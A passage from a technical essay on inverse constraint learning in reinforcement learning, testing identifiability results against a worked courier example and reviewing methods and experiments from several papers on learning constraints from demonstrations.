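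Their Lemma 3.2 extends this to any number of dimensions. Take |S||A| distinct optimal policies with occupancy measures ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. Suppose that each lies in the relative interior of the set of all occupancy measures, meaning away from its outer edge, and that none is a mixture of the others. Suppose also that the constraint binds for every one of them. The lemma then concludes that the true cost vector is, apart from its scale, the only nonzero vector c for which

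(ρᵢ − ρⱼ) · c = 0 for every pair of policies i and j.

Kim and colleagues draw the picture for |S||A| = 2, which means one state and two actions. The shares of time spent on the two actions must add up to 1, so the possible behaviours form a line segment rather than a two-dimensional region. The constraint cuts the segment at a single point, and two distinct policies cannot both be at that point. The picture is correct for a larger problem.

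### Testing the lemma on a courier's round

Suppose a courier's round alternates between a square and a park, beginning at the square. The courier crosses the square with probability p and the park with probability q, and otherwise walks round. With γ = 1/2, the square takes up two thirds of the discounted time and the park one third, whatever p and q are. Each crossing has cost 1, walking round has cost 0, and the budget is 1/3, so the constraint is 2p/3 + q/3 ≤ 1/3, or 2p + q ≤ 1.

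On weekdays, crossing the square saves the courier more time than crossing the park, so the courier makes the best use of the budget by crossing the square on half the visits and never crossing the park. At weekends, crossing the park saves more time, so the courier always crosses it and never crosses the square.

| | Cross the square | Walk round the square | Cross the park | Walk round the park |
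|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under any policy | 2p/3 | 2(1 − p)/3 | q/3 | (1 − q)/3 |
| Share of time on weekdays | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Share of time at weekends | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| True cost (budget 1/3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative cost (budget 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every policy is a point (p, q) in a square, and the constraint is the line from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1). The weekday and weekend demonstrations are the two ends of this line, so two tasks are enough to determine which policies are permitted.

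The lemma requires four demonstrations, and no four can meet its conditions. All the policies for which the constraint binds lie on one segment, and of any three points on a segment, the middle one is a mixture of the outer two. The two demonstrations that determine the line also fail the interior condition, since each leaves out one kind of crossing. Only a courier who saved the same amount at both places could choose a point in the middle, and that courier would be indifferent between all the points on the segment. For a demonstrator who maximises reward, the right condition is therefore that the constraint binds, rather than the interior condition.

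The lemma's conclusion fails as well. If c₁ to c₄ are the four costs in the order of the table, a cost vector is perpendicular to the difference between the weekday and weekend demonstrations whenever c₁ − c₂ − c₃ + c₄ = 0. This is one equation in four unknowns, so three independent directions satisfy it, and further demonstrations on the same segment only repeat the equation. One of the three directions is the true cost. Another adds the same amount to the costs of both actions at the square, and the third does the same at the park. Since the courier spends two thirds of the time at the square under every policy, adding 1 to both costs there adds 2/3 to the expected cost of every policy, and raising the budget by 2/3 cancels the change. The last row of the table makes these two changes, so its costs look quite different from the true ones but permit exactly the same policies.

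The same thing happens in every problem of this kind. The time spent in each state must equal the time flowing into it, which gives one equation per state, and together these equations also fix the total at 1. Occupancy measures therefore lie in a flat space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same number of independent equations for long-run averages. A binding constraint removes one more dimension, so the differences between demonstrations span at most |S|(|A| − 1) − 1 dimensions. This leaves at least |S| + 1 directions perpendicular to all of them, so the lemma's vector is never unique.

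Besides the true cost, the free directions are those of potential shaping. Give each state s any number η(s), and add to each cost

η(s) − γ × (the expected value of η at the next state).

When the shaping terms are summed over a whole round with discounting, everything cancels except the value of η at the starting state, so the expected cost of every policy shifts by the same amount. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe these directions for rewards and note that there are as many as there are states. Yue and colleagues' formula for feasible costs contains a shaping term of the same form.

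A corrected lemma requires |S|(|A| − 1) demonstrations rather than |S||A|. No demonstration may be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. (No corner of a square is a mixture of the other three, but each is a weighted average of them if one weight can be negative.) If the constraint binds in all the demonstrations, they determine the set of permitted policies exactly and the costs up to scale and shaping, with the budget adjusted to match. Knowing one policy that the demonstrator would have preferred is enough to tell which side of the boundary is permitted.

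### What "unique" can mean

As long as the round stays the same, the remaining freedom in the cost is a harmless normalisation in Lewbel's sense. But suppose the round begins in the park, which then takes up two thirds of the time. Under the true cost, the constraint becomes p + 2q ≤ 1, so the courier may cross the park on at most half the visits. Under the alternative cost, which no demonstration beginning at the square could have distinguished from the true one, the constraint becomes p + 2q ≤ 2, so the courier may cross the park every time.

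Prior knowledge can remove this freedom. If we know that walking round has zero cost in both places, we can rule out the alternative cost, and only the unit of measurement remains undetermined. In general, knowing the cost of one action in every state rules out all shaping. It is often reasonable to assume we know this, since many states have an obviously harmless action, such as standing still.

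Soft-optimal demonstrators can reveal the costs with fewer tasks. If we know the rewards and how strongly the courier's choices respond to them, we can calculate how often the courier would cross each place without a constraint. The amounts by which the observed rates fall short of these, measured in log-odds, are proportional to the costs of the two crossings. The optimality conditions of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour imply that one such task can determine a single binding constraint up to scale and shaping. Any error in the assumed degree of randomness, however, causes an error in the inferred costs.

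The lemma also doesn't help with forbidden sets. If crossing the square is banned, every law-abiding courier has p = 0, which is on the boundary of the possible behaviours. We must then prove that a place is safe by seeing a demonstrator visit it, or that it is forbidden by seeing a demonstrator pass up a better path through it. New tasks help by supplying more visits and more rejected paths.

### A weaker condition for new tasks

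Even with the corrected count, exact recovery takes a great many tasks. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves per cell would need 300 suitable demonstrations. Kim and colleagues therefore give a second condition, which drops the aim of finding the true constraint. Tasks come at random from some fixed distribution, and the learner will later face new tasks from the same distribution. The learner chooses among N candidate constraints, each of which permits at least one policy, and the demonstrators keep to the true constraint on average. The number of tasks needed is then of the order of

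(T/ε)² × log(N/δ)

where T is the number of steps in a task, ε the acceptable error in a policy's total cost, and δ the acceptable probability of failure. With this many tasks, and enough rounds of the game, at least one of the constraints found leads to policies that come close to the demonstrators in both reward and true cost, on average over new tasks.

The number of tasks needed no longer depends on the number of states, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It is still large. For 95 per cent confidence and an error of 0.1 per step, the constants in the proof give about 3,500 tasks with a million candidates and about 2,100 with a thousand.

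Because the guarantee is an average, it allows a serious violation on a rare task. The learned constraint may also be wrong anywhere the usual tasks give no reason to go.

### Ants in a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the game on single tasks, using a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, that earned reward for moving in one direction. The constraint was either a speed limit or a diagonal line on the ground. The demonstrators were policies trained under the true constraint, and the learner saw 20 trajectories. It could only learn constraints that were linear in speed or position. Between the first round and the tenth, the error in the learned constraint fell from 0.249 to 0.006 for the speed limit, and from 0.052 to 0.000 (rounded to three decimals) for the line. One task was enough because the form of the constraint was known and the constraint was binding.

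Kim and colleagues also tested a version of the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues, and their version had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. This comparison shows little about the original method because they changed it in three ways. They replaced hit-and-run sampling with a policy search because the ant's trajectories have over a thousand steps in a space of about 30 dimensions, which allows far too many possibilities for hit-and-run sampling. They also replaced the integer program with a regression and fitted the constraint only once. On the speed limit, their own method did no better after a single round.

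The test with several tasks used a maze with walls that the ant could walk through, and each step inside a wall counted as one violation. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column, and there were two starting points on the left. A neural network represented the constraint and received demonstrations from all ten tasks. After one round of the game, the learned policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations on every task. Over further rounds, the network approximately recovered the walls.

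A network trained on a single task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained ten networks, one per task, and combined their outputs using the average or the maximum. Neither worked, probably because each network learns to mark whatever its own demonstrator did not do as forbidden. If only one task uses a corridor, the other nine networks mark it as forbidden, even though that one use should have been enough to show that it is allowed. Taking the maximum is worse, since a single network can close a corridor that the other nine leave open.

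### Is recovering the constraint the wrong goal?

Kim and colleagues call recovery of the constraint "a red herring on realistic problems". Recovery means estimating the constraint everywhere, even in places no task will ever lead to, and it requires optimal demonstrators. It is enough for a robot to earn the demonstrator's reward at no greater risk. Two of their results support this. In the maze, the policies matched the demonstrators before the method had fully recovered the walls. When they added noise to the ant's actions in the single-task demonstrations, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but its policies still earned more than the noisy demonstrators and were just as safe.

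All ten tasks in the maze evaluation were also training tasks. A delivery to the middle of the maze might need a corridor that no demonstrator used, and success on the ten known routes doesn't show whether the learned constraint leaves that corridor open. Kim and colleagues themselves criticise a method by David Lindner and colleagues, which permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, because it may do very badly on a new task. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a robot that had learned a constraint on carrying a tray could apply it around a T-shaped object it had not encountered before, so it had no demonstrated route past the object to match.

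We can match the demonstrator without learning a constraint, by adding a correction to the reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal and then maximising the corrected reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this shortcut with learning an explicit cost in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their upper bound on the number of samples is lower for the shortcut by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. But a change in the reward or the dynamics can cancel the correction and make the resulting policy unsafe, as when the courier's charge of 1.5 for crossing the square stopped working as a ban once the roadworks began. They prove that a learned cost, by contrast, preserves safety wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap.

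This argument leaves the method of Kim and colleagues intact, since their method keeps the constraint separate from the reward and plans with it again for each new task. It does undermine the idea that matching behaviour is all we should want. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the constraint this game recovers depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, which is a further problem when the constraint is used on a new machine. Even a change as small as starting the courier's round in the park separated two constraints that had fitted every demonstration. Kim and colleagues are right that recovering the constraint is more than anyone needs for a robot that will do the same kinds of task with the same body. But if the robot will do something else, the old tasks may never have tested the parts of the constraint that matter.

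### Choosing tasks on purpose

The number of tasks is a poor measure of their variety. The courier with the square and the park would give the same demonstration on a hundred weekdays, which would never determine the line, while one weekend does. An observer who can choose the tasks should therefore look for tasks where the constraint will bind somewhere new.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) studies robots that must avoid an obstacle of unknown shape. The demonstrator always prefers short, smooth paths, and the learner chooses where each path starts and ends. For the demonstrations so far, the method tries to satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions with the unknown constraint's multiplier set to zero. At the moments where this is impossible, the constraint must have been binding, which means the robot was at the obstacle's boundary.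 The conditions then give the direction in which the constraint tightens, though not how steeply.

The method fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to these points and directions. It draws several possible obstacles from this distribution and finds the point on each obstacle's surface where the distribution is most uncertain. It then looks for a start and a goal such that the shortest path between them would press against the obstacle at that point. If the surface bulges outwards there, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge, so that the demonstrator has to go round it. If the surface curves inwards, they should lie along the direction in which the constraint tightens. Because the true shape of the surface is unknown, the demonstrator provides a demonstration for each case. The method adds both to the data and repeats the process.

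Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured accuracy as the share of randomly sampled points that each method correctly labelled safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Accuracy with chosen tasks | Accuracy with random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, three obstacles | 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% | 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |
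| Point moving in three dimensions | 99.14% | 97.24% |
| Point moving in two dimensions, rectangular obstacle | 97.62% | 96.92% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks cut the errors to about a seventh. Both methods labelled most of the space correctly, and for the unicycle they differed mainly near the edges of the obstacles. Qiu and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm with seven joints. They report fewer errors than with random tasks but give no percentage, because sampling a seven-dimensional space is difficult.

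The gain was smallest for the rectangle, probably in part because of its flat sides. A path straight along a wall reveals nothing about the wall, whichever endpoints the learner chooses. Similarly, no choice of trip could determine the last two cells on Chou and colleagues' 5-by-5 grid. Choosing tasks lets the learner reach the limit of what demonstrations can reveal with fewer demonstrations, but it doesn't change that limit. No demonstrator goes deep inside an obstacle, so the correct labels there come from the Gaussian process and its assumption that the constraint varies smoothly.

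The learner also has to pick starting points without knowing the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues require each start and goal to be safe under the sampled obstacle, but they require only a 55 per cent probability of safety under the full distribution, and only 30 per cent for some starting points. An unsafe choice does no harm in a simulation. A person asked to start from a forbidden place could refuse, which would reveal something about the constraint, but the algorithm has no step for recording a refusal.

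## If the goals are unknown, can a preference be told from a prohibition?

Most of the methods so far require the observer to know, at least roughly, what the demonstrator wants. Without this, an observer who sees a stranger avoid a square may not be able to tell whether the stranger dislikes crossing it or isn't allowed to.

### A courier who crosses on half of all trips

Let d be the reward for crossing a square minus the reward for walking round it. A soft-optimal courier crosses more often the larger d is, and a number called the temperature sets how random the choice remains. At a temperature of 1,

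P(cross) = eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ)

A courier with d = 2 therefore crosses on 88 per cent of trips. Suppose a rule caps crossings at 50 per cent of trips. The courier would like to cross more often, so crosses on exactly 50 per cent. But a courier with d = 0, who is indifferent and faces no rule, also crosses on 50 per cent.

| What the observer knows | What crossing on 50 per cent of trips implies |
|---|---|
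| d is 2 | The cap is exactly 50 per cent |
| d is 0 | The cap is 50 per cent or higher, or there is no cap |
| The cap is 50 per cent | d is 0 or more |
| The cap is 75 per cent | d is exactly 0 |
| Neither d nor the cap | Either d is 0 and the cap is at least 50 per cent, or the cap is 50 per cent and d is at least 0 |

This is the driver's problem again, with d in place of the desired speed and the cap in place of the speed limit.

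A total ban is easier to recognise if the courier is soft-optimal and so takes each permitted action some of the time. Even with d = −7, such a courier crosses about once in 1,100 trips, but in a record of a hundred trips a ban and a strong dislike would usually look the same. The inference also depends entirely on the assumed randomness, because a courier who always takes the better route will never cross, even if walking round is only slightly better.

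### How a penalty can replace a constraint

The two explanations of the 50 per cent are an example of a general result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a soft-optimal demonstrator under a constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with the reward

r(s, a) − λc(s, a)

where c is the cost that the constraint limits and λ is its multiplier.

To see why, suppose the demonstrator can choose any policy but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. If λ is too low, the demonstrator's total cost exceeds the budget. As λ rises, the total falls, and at some λ it equals the budget. The policy chosen at that λ is also the best one under the constraint, because any other policy within the budget has no higher total cost, so the demonstrator would have chosen it if it gave more reward. If the constraint is slack, λ is zero.

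For the courier with d = 2, a cap of 50 per cent acts as a penalty of 2 on crossing, which cancels its whole advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same rewards with a cap of 75 per cent. The odds of crossing are then 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so an observer who ignored the cap would conclude that crossing is worth 1.10 more than walking round. It is worth 2 more, and the difference of 0.90 is the penalty from the cap.

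The result requires some policy that takes every action sometimes but leaves part of the budget unspent, which excludes a total ban. It also requires a single best policy for every reward, which the soft-optimal model guarantees. Without that model's randomness, the equivalence no longer holds. In the courier example, crossing has a reward of 10, walking round has a reward of 9, and the courier may cross on at most a quarter of trips. A strictly optimal courier always crosses if the penalty for crossing is below 1 and never crosses if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two routes are equally good, so crossing on every trip is as good as crossing on a quarter of them, and no penalty can make the courier keep to a quarter.

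### What the behaviour reveals about the reward

If the observer knows the constraints, the unknown is the reward. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with a temperature of 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + [η(s) − γ × (the expected value of η at the next state)] + λ₁c₁(s, a) + λ₂c₂(s, a) + …

The first term comes from the observed choices. The term in square brackets is potential shaping, where η can take any value in each state. The remaining terms are the costs of the binding constraints, each multiplied by any nonnegative number. The set of all possible sums of these remaining terms is called a cone. Slack constraints add nothing to it.

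Potential shaping moves reward from one moment to another without changing which policy is best. Suppose a courier at a junction can turn left to a square or right to a park before going home. One courier gets a reward of 1 for being in the square. Another gets nothing for being in the square but gets a reward of 0.9 for turning left. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now, so the two couriers value the left turn equally and behave identically. Setting η to −1 at the square and 0 everywhere else turns the first courier's reward into the second's.

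The cone can be seen in the courier's round from the previous section, where the courier crosses the square on a share p of visits and the park on a share q, and the constraint is 2p + q ≤ 1. Suppose a soft-optimal courier has p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, which uses the whole budget. The odds of crossing are 1 to 4 at the square and 3 to 2 at the park, and their logarithms are −1.39 and 0.41. Relative to walking round, the rewards for crossing are therefore

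−1.39 + λ at the square and 0.41 + λ at the park

for some λ of zero or more. The observer cannot tell whether the courier likes crossing the square, because λ could be 0 or 5. But λ cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, so crossing the park must be worth 1.79 more than crossing the square. Each binding constraint adds only one unknown number, however many places the round includes.

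This result depends on the form of randomness. If a demonstrator never takes some permitted action, that action's reward could be lower by any amount without changing the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with a different form of regularisation, in which the demonstrator always takes the second of two actions. The second action's reward is 2 higher than the first's, but an observer can infer only that it is at least 1 higher. So behaviour may give only a lower bound on the strength of a preference, even when the only constraint is that probabilities cannot be negative.

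### When the explanations predict different behaviour

If someone repeals the 50 per cent cap, the courier with d = 2 starts crossing on 88 per cent of trips, while the indifferent courier stays at 50. Loosening the cap to 60 per cent also distinguishes them. Tightening it to 25 per cent doesn't, because both then cross on 25 per cent of trips. An observer who can change the rule therefore learns more about preferences by relaxing it than by tightening it, though relaxing it may be unwise if the rule protects someone.

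Changing the round can also distinguish the explanations. Take the courier with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, and suppose the true λ is 2. If the round begins in the park instead of the square, the constraint becomes p + 2q ≤ 1. A courier with the penalised rewards keeps crossing as before, because the rewards and the choices at each place are the same. That makes p + 2q equal to 1.4, which is 40 per cent over the budget. A courier under the real constraint would reduce p to about 0.12 and q to about 0.44. A penalty of 2 no longer reproduces this behaviour, and would have to rise to 2.64 to do so.

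Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the dynamics change. A courier who likes the square and one who likes turning left make the same trips as long as the left turn at the junction leads to the square. If the left turn starts leading to the park and the right turn to the square, the first courier will turn right and the second will still turn left.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove how much an observer must know to avoid these errors. For soft-optimal demonstrators, the rewards that fit the demonstrations all predict the same behaviour under every small change in the dynamics and every possible budget only if each differs from the true reward by an amount that is constant across states and actions. The converse also holds, because adding the same amount to the reward of every state and action changes no choice.

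The proof first makes the budget so large that the constraint no longer binds. Two rewards that differ by some multiple of the cost then lead to different behaviour, so the observer must have ruled out that difference, leaving only shaping. However small the permitted changes in the dynamics, some pair of new transition laws share only constant shaping, so a reward that predicts correctly under both must be right up to a constant. Therefore, if the observer is willing to consider any reward and there is more than one state, the demonstrations never meet the condition.

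An observer can meet the condition by assuming in advance that the reward has a restricted form. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the demonstrations determine the reward exactly if no nonzero reward of that form is a combination of shaping and constraint costs. Someone who knows the dynamics and the costs can check this with a short calculation. No such restriction exists for the courier with a single square, because every reward for the two actions is a constant plus some multiple of the cost of crossing, but larger problems leave more room for one.

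The test used a grid of 36 cells. Two cells carried a reward, and the demonstrator could spend at most 2 per cent of discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The learner received the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the table shows how far the best policy for the learned reward fell short of the demonstrator's best policy on that total.

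| What the learner assumed | Loss with the original limits | Loss after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct limits, rewards only in the 20 edge cells | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct limits, rewards in any of the 36 cells | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| No limits, rewards only in the 20 edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No limits, rewards in any of the 36 cells | 0.01 | 0.59 |

In the bottom two rows, the learner that ignored the limits did better on the original problem when it could put rewards anywhere, because it could then imitate the limits with penalties. Once the limits were gone, the same freedom made it do worse. A close match to the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found what the demonstrator wants.

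### Why several demonstrators do not share a penalty

Observing several demonstrators under the same rule seems to make it possible to tell a preference from a prohibition. The demonstrators want different things but share the rule, so a learner might look for one penalty that explains everyone's behaviour.

This fails even for the simplest cap. Under a limit of 50 per cent, a courier with d = 1 behaves as if crossing carried a penalty of 1, and a courier with d = 2 as if it carried a penalty of 2. The rule is the same, but its price depends on how much each courier wants to break it. (Kim and colleagues allowed for this in their multi-task game by giving each task its own multiplier.)

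Lindner, Chen and colleagues prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2024) that even if the observer knows every reward, there may be no single penalty that makes every demonstrator's behaviour optimal. In their example there are two actions, and the rules allow each at most half the time, so everyone must split their time evenly. One demonstrator values the actions equally, and the other values the second action 1 more than the first. A penalty makes an even split optimal only if it leaves the two actions equally attractive. For the first demonstrator, the penalty must therefore be the same for both actions, but for the other it must be 1 larger for the second action, so no single penalty works for both demonstrators.

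This example also shows that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe with only one demonstrator. Any reward that makes the even split optimal also makes it optimal to always take the same action, which breaks the rules.

### Behaviour that is safe under every explanation

Lindner and colleagues therefore look for behaviour that must be permitted whatever the demonstrators wanted, rather than trying to tell preferences from prohibitions. They assume that every demonstrator obeys the same constraints, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as time spent speeding or time spent too close to another car. The weights, the budgets, the number of constraints and the rewards can all be unknown.

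The list f(π) gives the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The learner permits every policy whose list is a weighted average of the demonstrators' lists, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The set of these averages is called the convex hull of the demonstrations.

The proof that this is safe takes one step. Because a cost is linear in the features, the cost of an averaged policy is the same average of the demonstrators' costs. If each demonstrator's cost is at most ξ, then

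w₁ × cost₁ + w₂ × cost₂ + … ≤ w₁ξ + w₂ξ + … = ξ

The argument does not use the demonstrators' rewards, and it requires the demonstrators to be safe but not optimal. If the learner has to estimate the features from a limited number of runs, it can still guarantee that any amount by which a policy exceeds the budget will probably be no larger than a chosen small amount.

On the courier's round, p and q can serve as the two features. One courier crosses the square on half of all visits and never crosses the park, which gives the point (1/2, 0). Another always crosses the park and never the square, which gives (0, 1). The hull is the line segment between these points. It includes (1/4, 1/2), which a new courier can achieve by tossing a coin before each round to choose which of the two to copy. The point (0.1, 0.1) lies outside the hull. The learner cannot conclude that this policy is safe, even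 though it involves less crossing than either courier's, because a rule could require some crossing. If a third courier never crosses either place, the hull becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1), which is exactly the set of policies that 2p + q ≤ 1 permits.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe. The sides of the hull could be the true constraints, in which case every policy outside it would be forbidden. In partial identification terms, the hull is a sharp bound on what is safe.

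Proving that something is forbidden is harder, because the demonstrators might all have been indifferent. They would then have had no reason to go beyond what they did, and everything outside the hull might be permitted. Lindner and colleagues rule out indifference with two assumptions. Each demonstrator must be strictly optimal for some reward that is linear in the features, and that reward must rank at least two of the demonstrations differently. Suppose one courier never crosses a square and another crosses it on 50 per cent of trips. Under these assumptions, the second courier must prefer crossing to not crossing and would have crossed more often if allowed, so crossing on more than 50 per cent of trips must be forbidden.

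The second assumption is often mild, as they say, for people with varied goals, but it excludes the indifferent courier who made the 50 per cent ambiguous. It also proves less in larger problems. With the three couriers on the round, it does not show that always crossing both the square and the park is forbidden. The courier at (1/2, 0) may want to cross the square but strongly dislike crossing the park, and the courier at (0, 1) may have the opposite tastes. Both would then reject that policy even if it were permitted. The three demonstrations therefore prove that the whole triangle is safe, but do not prove that there is any unsafe behaviour outside it.

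### Testing the convex hull

Lindner and colleagues compared their convex hull method with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning on 10-by-10 grids. Each grid had 20 goals and ten cells that the agent could visit only a limited amount. One version averaged the rewards it inferred from the demonstrators, another learned a shared penalty alongside separate rewards, and the third received the true rewards and had to learn only the penalty. None learned safe policies. The convex hull method produced safe policies every time, and with more demonstrations its rewards approached the best that any safe policy could earn. This held when the goals moved, and when a fifth of the agent's moves were random during training but all were deterministic afterwards.

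An idealised imitator repeated whichever demonstrated policy scored best on the new task. With unchanged dynamics, it did exactly as well as the convex hull method, even on new goals, because a linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull and every corner is a demonstration. When the dynamics changed, the copied policies became unsafe because the same actions now led to different places. The hull method plans again under the new dynamics and requires the feature totals to stay inside the hull, so its guarantee still holds.

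The second test used a simulated road junction. The rules limited speeding and driving too close to another car to 20 per cent of steps each, leaving the road to 10 per cent and collisions to 5 per cent. In one version, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the learner then had to drive straight on. In another, the surrounding drivers became more aggressive after training. The hull method was consistently safe and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, its planner sometimes failed to find any policy inside the hull, and the car stopped before the junction. The inverse reinforcement learning method usually avoided crashes but broke the rules on speed and distance, more often on the new task. Lindner and colleagues think its penalty was no longer the right size, as one would expect if the penalty needed to enforce a rule depends on the task.

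With familiar dynamics and linear rewards, the hull method does no better than repeating the best demonstration. The grid results therefore support Kim and colleagues' objection that mixtures of demonstrated behaviour may do badly on a new task. The apparent counterexample, in which a car drives straight on although every demonstration shows a turn, depends on the choice of features. Lindner and colleagues gave the constraint learner only four: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. A car going straight can match a mixture of turning cars on all four. If "went straight" had been a fifth feature, every demonstration would have scored zero on it, and the hull would have excluded going straight. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that using all the features would require more, and more varied, demonstrations.

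The objection is therefore right about the method's limits, but without more information no other method can go further and keep the same guarantee. Leaving a feature out means assuming that no rule depends on it, which is reasonable for the direction a car takes at an ordinary junction but wrong where going straight is illegal.

The limits matter less once the demonstrations cover enough varied tasks. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the demonstrators are optimal for linear rewards, the hull will eventually contain the best safe policy for almost every task. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of corners of the true safe set. For a set with ten corners, the paper's formula gives about 1,060 demonstrations to keep the chance of any loss on a new task below 5 per cent. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

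### Splitting a reward into two parts

Another approach keeps the idea of a learned reward but tries to separate the part that belongs to the task from the part that belongs to the constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* does this in three steps:

1. Infer a single reward that explains the demonstrations, ignoring constraints.
2. Among the rewards that depend only on certain hand-chosen task features, such as the distance to the goal, find the one whose own policy comes closest to the demonstrated behaviour.
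3. Subtract it from the overall reward, and treat what remains as the negative of a constraint cost.

For a new task, the learner combines the remainder with the task's reward and limits the cost at each step to the highest value found in any demonstration.

In the main test, a simulated tray task, the robot had to carry an object to a goal without tilting it more than 15 degrees. It learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then ran 6,000 trials with three types of object, half of them with new start and goal positions. The method succeeded in up to 89 per cent of trials, and on new objects it outperformed the next best method by up to 72 per cent. In a separate reaching task, the inferred constraint was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, which suggests that the method had separated the constraint from the task. The constraints learned by the competing methods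 still contained much of the task.

The method's division between preferences and constraints depends on which task features the researcher picks. If a courier dislikes wet grass and the task features include only the distance to the goal, the method counts the dislike as part of the constraint. It can also mistake a constraint for a preference. For the courier with d = 2 and a cap of 50 per cent, step 1 finds a reward difference of 0. If the task features can express a reward for crossing, step 2 attributes all of this indifference to the task. Step 3 then has nothing left to attribute to a constraint, so the method misses the cap.

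The split therefore works only if the task features cannot reproduce the constraint's effect, which is close to the condition that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour place on the form of the reward. In the tray, wall-following and wiping tests, the demonstrators' true reward depended only on the distance to the goal, and the researchers chose task features to match. These tests show that the method can recover a constraint when the task features are chosen correctly, but a real demonstrator may care about more than reaching the goal.

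### Demonstrators with different goals

An observer can tell a preference from a prohibition by watching many demonstrators, even when watching one would not be enough. Suppose many couriers serve the same square, with d spread evenly from −2 to 2. Without a cap, almost none of them cross on exactly 50 per cent of trips. With a cap of 50 per cent, the half with d above 0 all do, and nobody crosses more often. An observer who sees this pattern can infer the cap without knowing what any individual courier wants, because without a cap half the couriers would have to be exactly indifferent and none of the rest could like crossing. That is possible but would be a remarkable coincidence. The inference does depend on an assumption about how rewards vary across people.

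Shah and colleagues study groups of demonstrators who have different goals but share a set of forbidden cells on a grid. The observer knows only the recorded paths, which aren't labelled by group, the number of groups, and the type of terrain in each cell. Their method repeatedly estimates how likely each path is to have come from each group, and adjusts each group's preference for each terrain to fit those paths. It then forbids unvisited cells one at a time. Forbidding such a cell removes alternatives that the demonstrators did not take, so it can only make the recorded paths more probable. The method stops when forbidding the best remaining cell would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

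In Shah and colleagues' main example, ten paths came from demonstrators who liked grass and ten from demonstrators who liked rocks. Neither group could enter water. The method recovered both preferences and marked the water cells as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells that nobody had happened to visit. The researchers warn that a threshold that is too low marks a tile as forbidden when the demonstrators merely disliked it. The method therefore relies on the threshold to separate preferences from prohibitions, but the demonstrations do not determine its correct value.

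They also ran the method 50 times with two groups and 50 times with everyone in a single group.

| Average over 50 runs | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked cells that were really forbidden | 86% | 87% |
| Share of forbidden cells that the method marked | 94% | 96% |
| Mean squared error of the constraint | 0.027 | 0.023 |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Modelling the two groups separately fits the paths slightly better but hardly helps to find the forbidden cells. The version with one group is almost as accurate, so separating the groups also explains little of the method's advantage over two older methods, which had errors of 0.25 and 0.36 in a separate comparison. Most of the evidence about the forbidden cells seems to be that neither group entered them, which a learner can use without knowing who had which goal.

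The method also learned that both groups disliked water, which matched the signs of the weights Shah and colleagues gave them. But if every water cell is forbidden, no permitted path touches water, and a demonstrator who loves water behaves exactly like one who hates it. The demonstrations and the ban together therefore cannot have determined the correct sign. An observer who treated the dislike as a finding would wrongly predict that a demonstrator who loves water would still avoid it if the ban were lifted.

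## When many constraints fit, which one does a learning algorithm return?

A learner that forbids unvisited cells one at a time needs a rule for when to stop, and a different rule would produce a different forbidden set from the same paths. Any algorithm that returns a single constraint needs a rule for choosing among the many that usually fit the demonstrations. Researchers often put this rule in a penalty term or a definition, where it is easy to miss, but it determines whether the algorithm forbids each place the demonstrator had no reason to go.

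### Why likelihood favours forbidding

Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume a demonstrator who is soft-optimal over whole trajectories. If the constraint C permits a trajectory ξ with reward R(ξ), its probability is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

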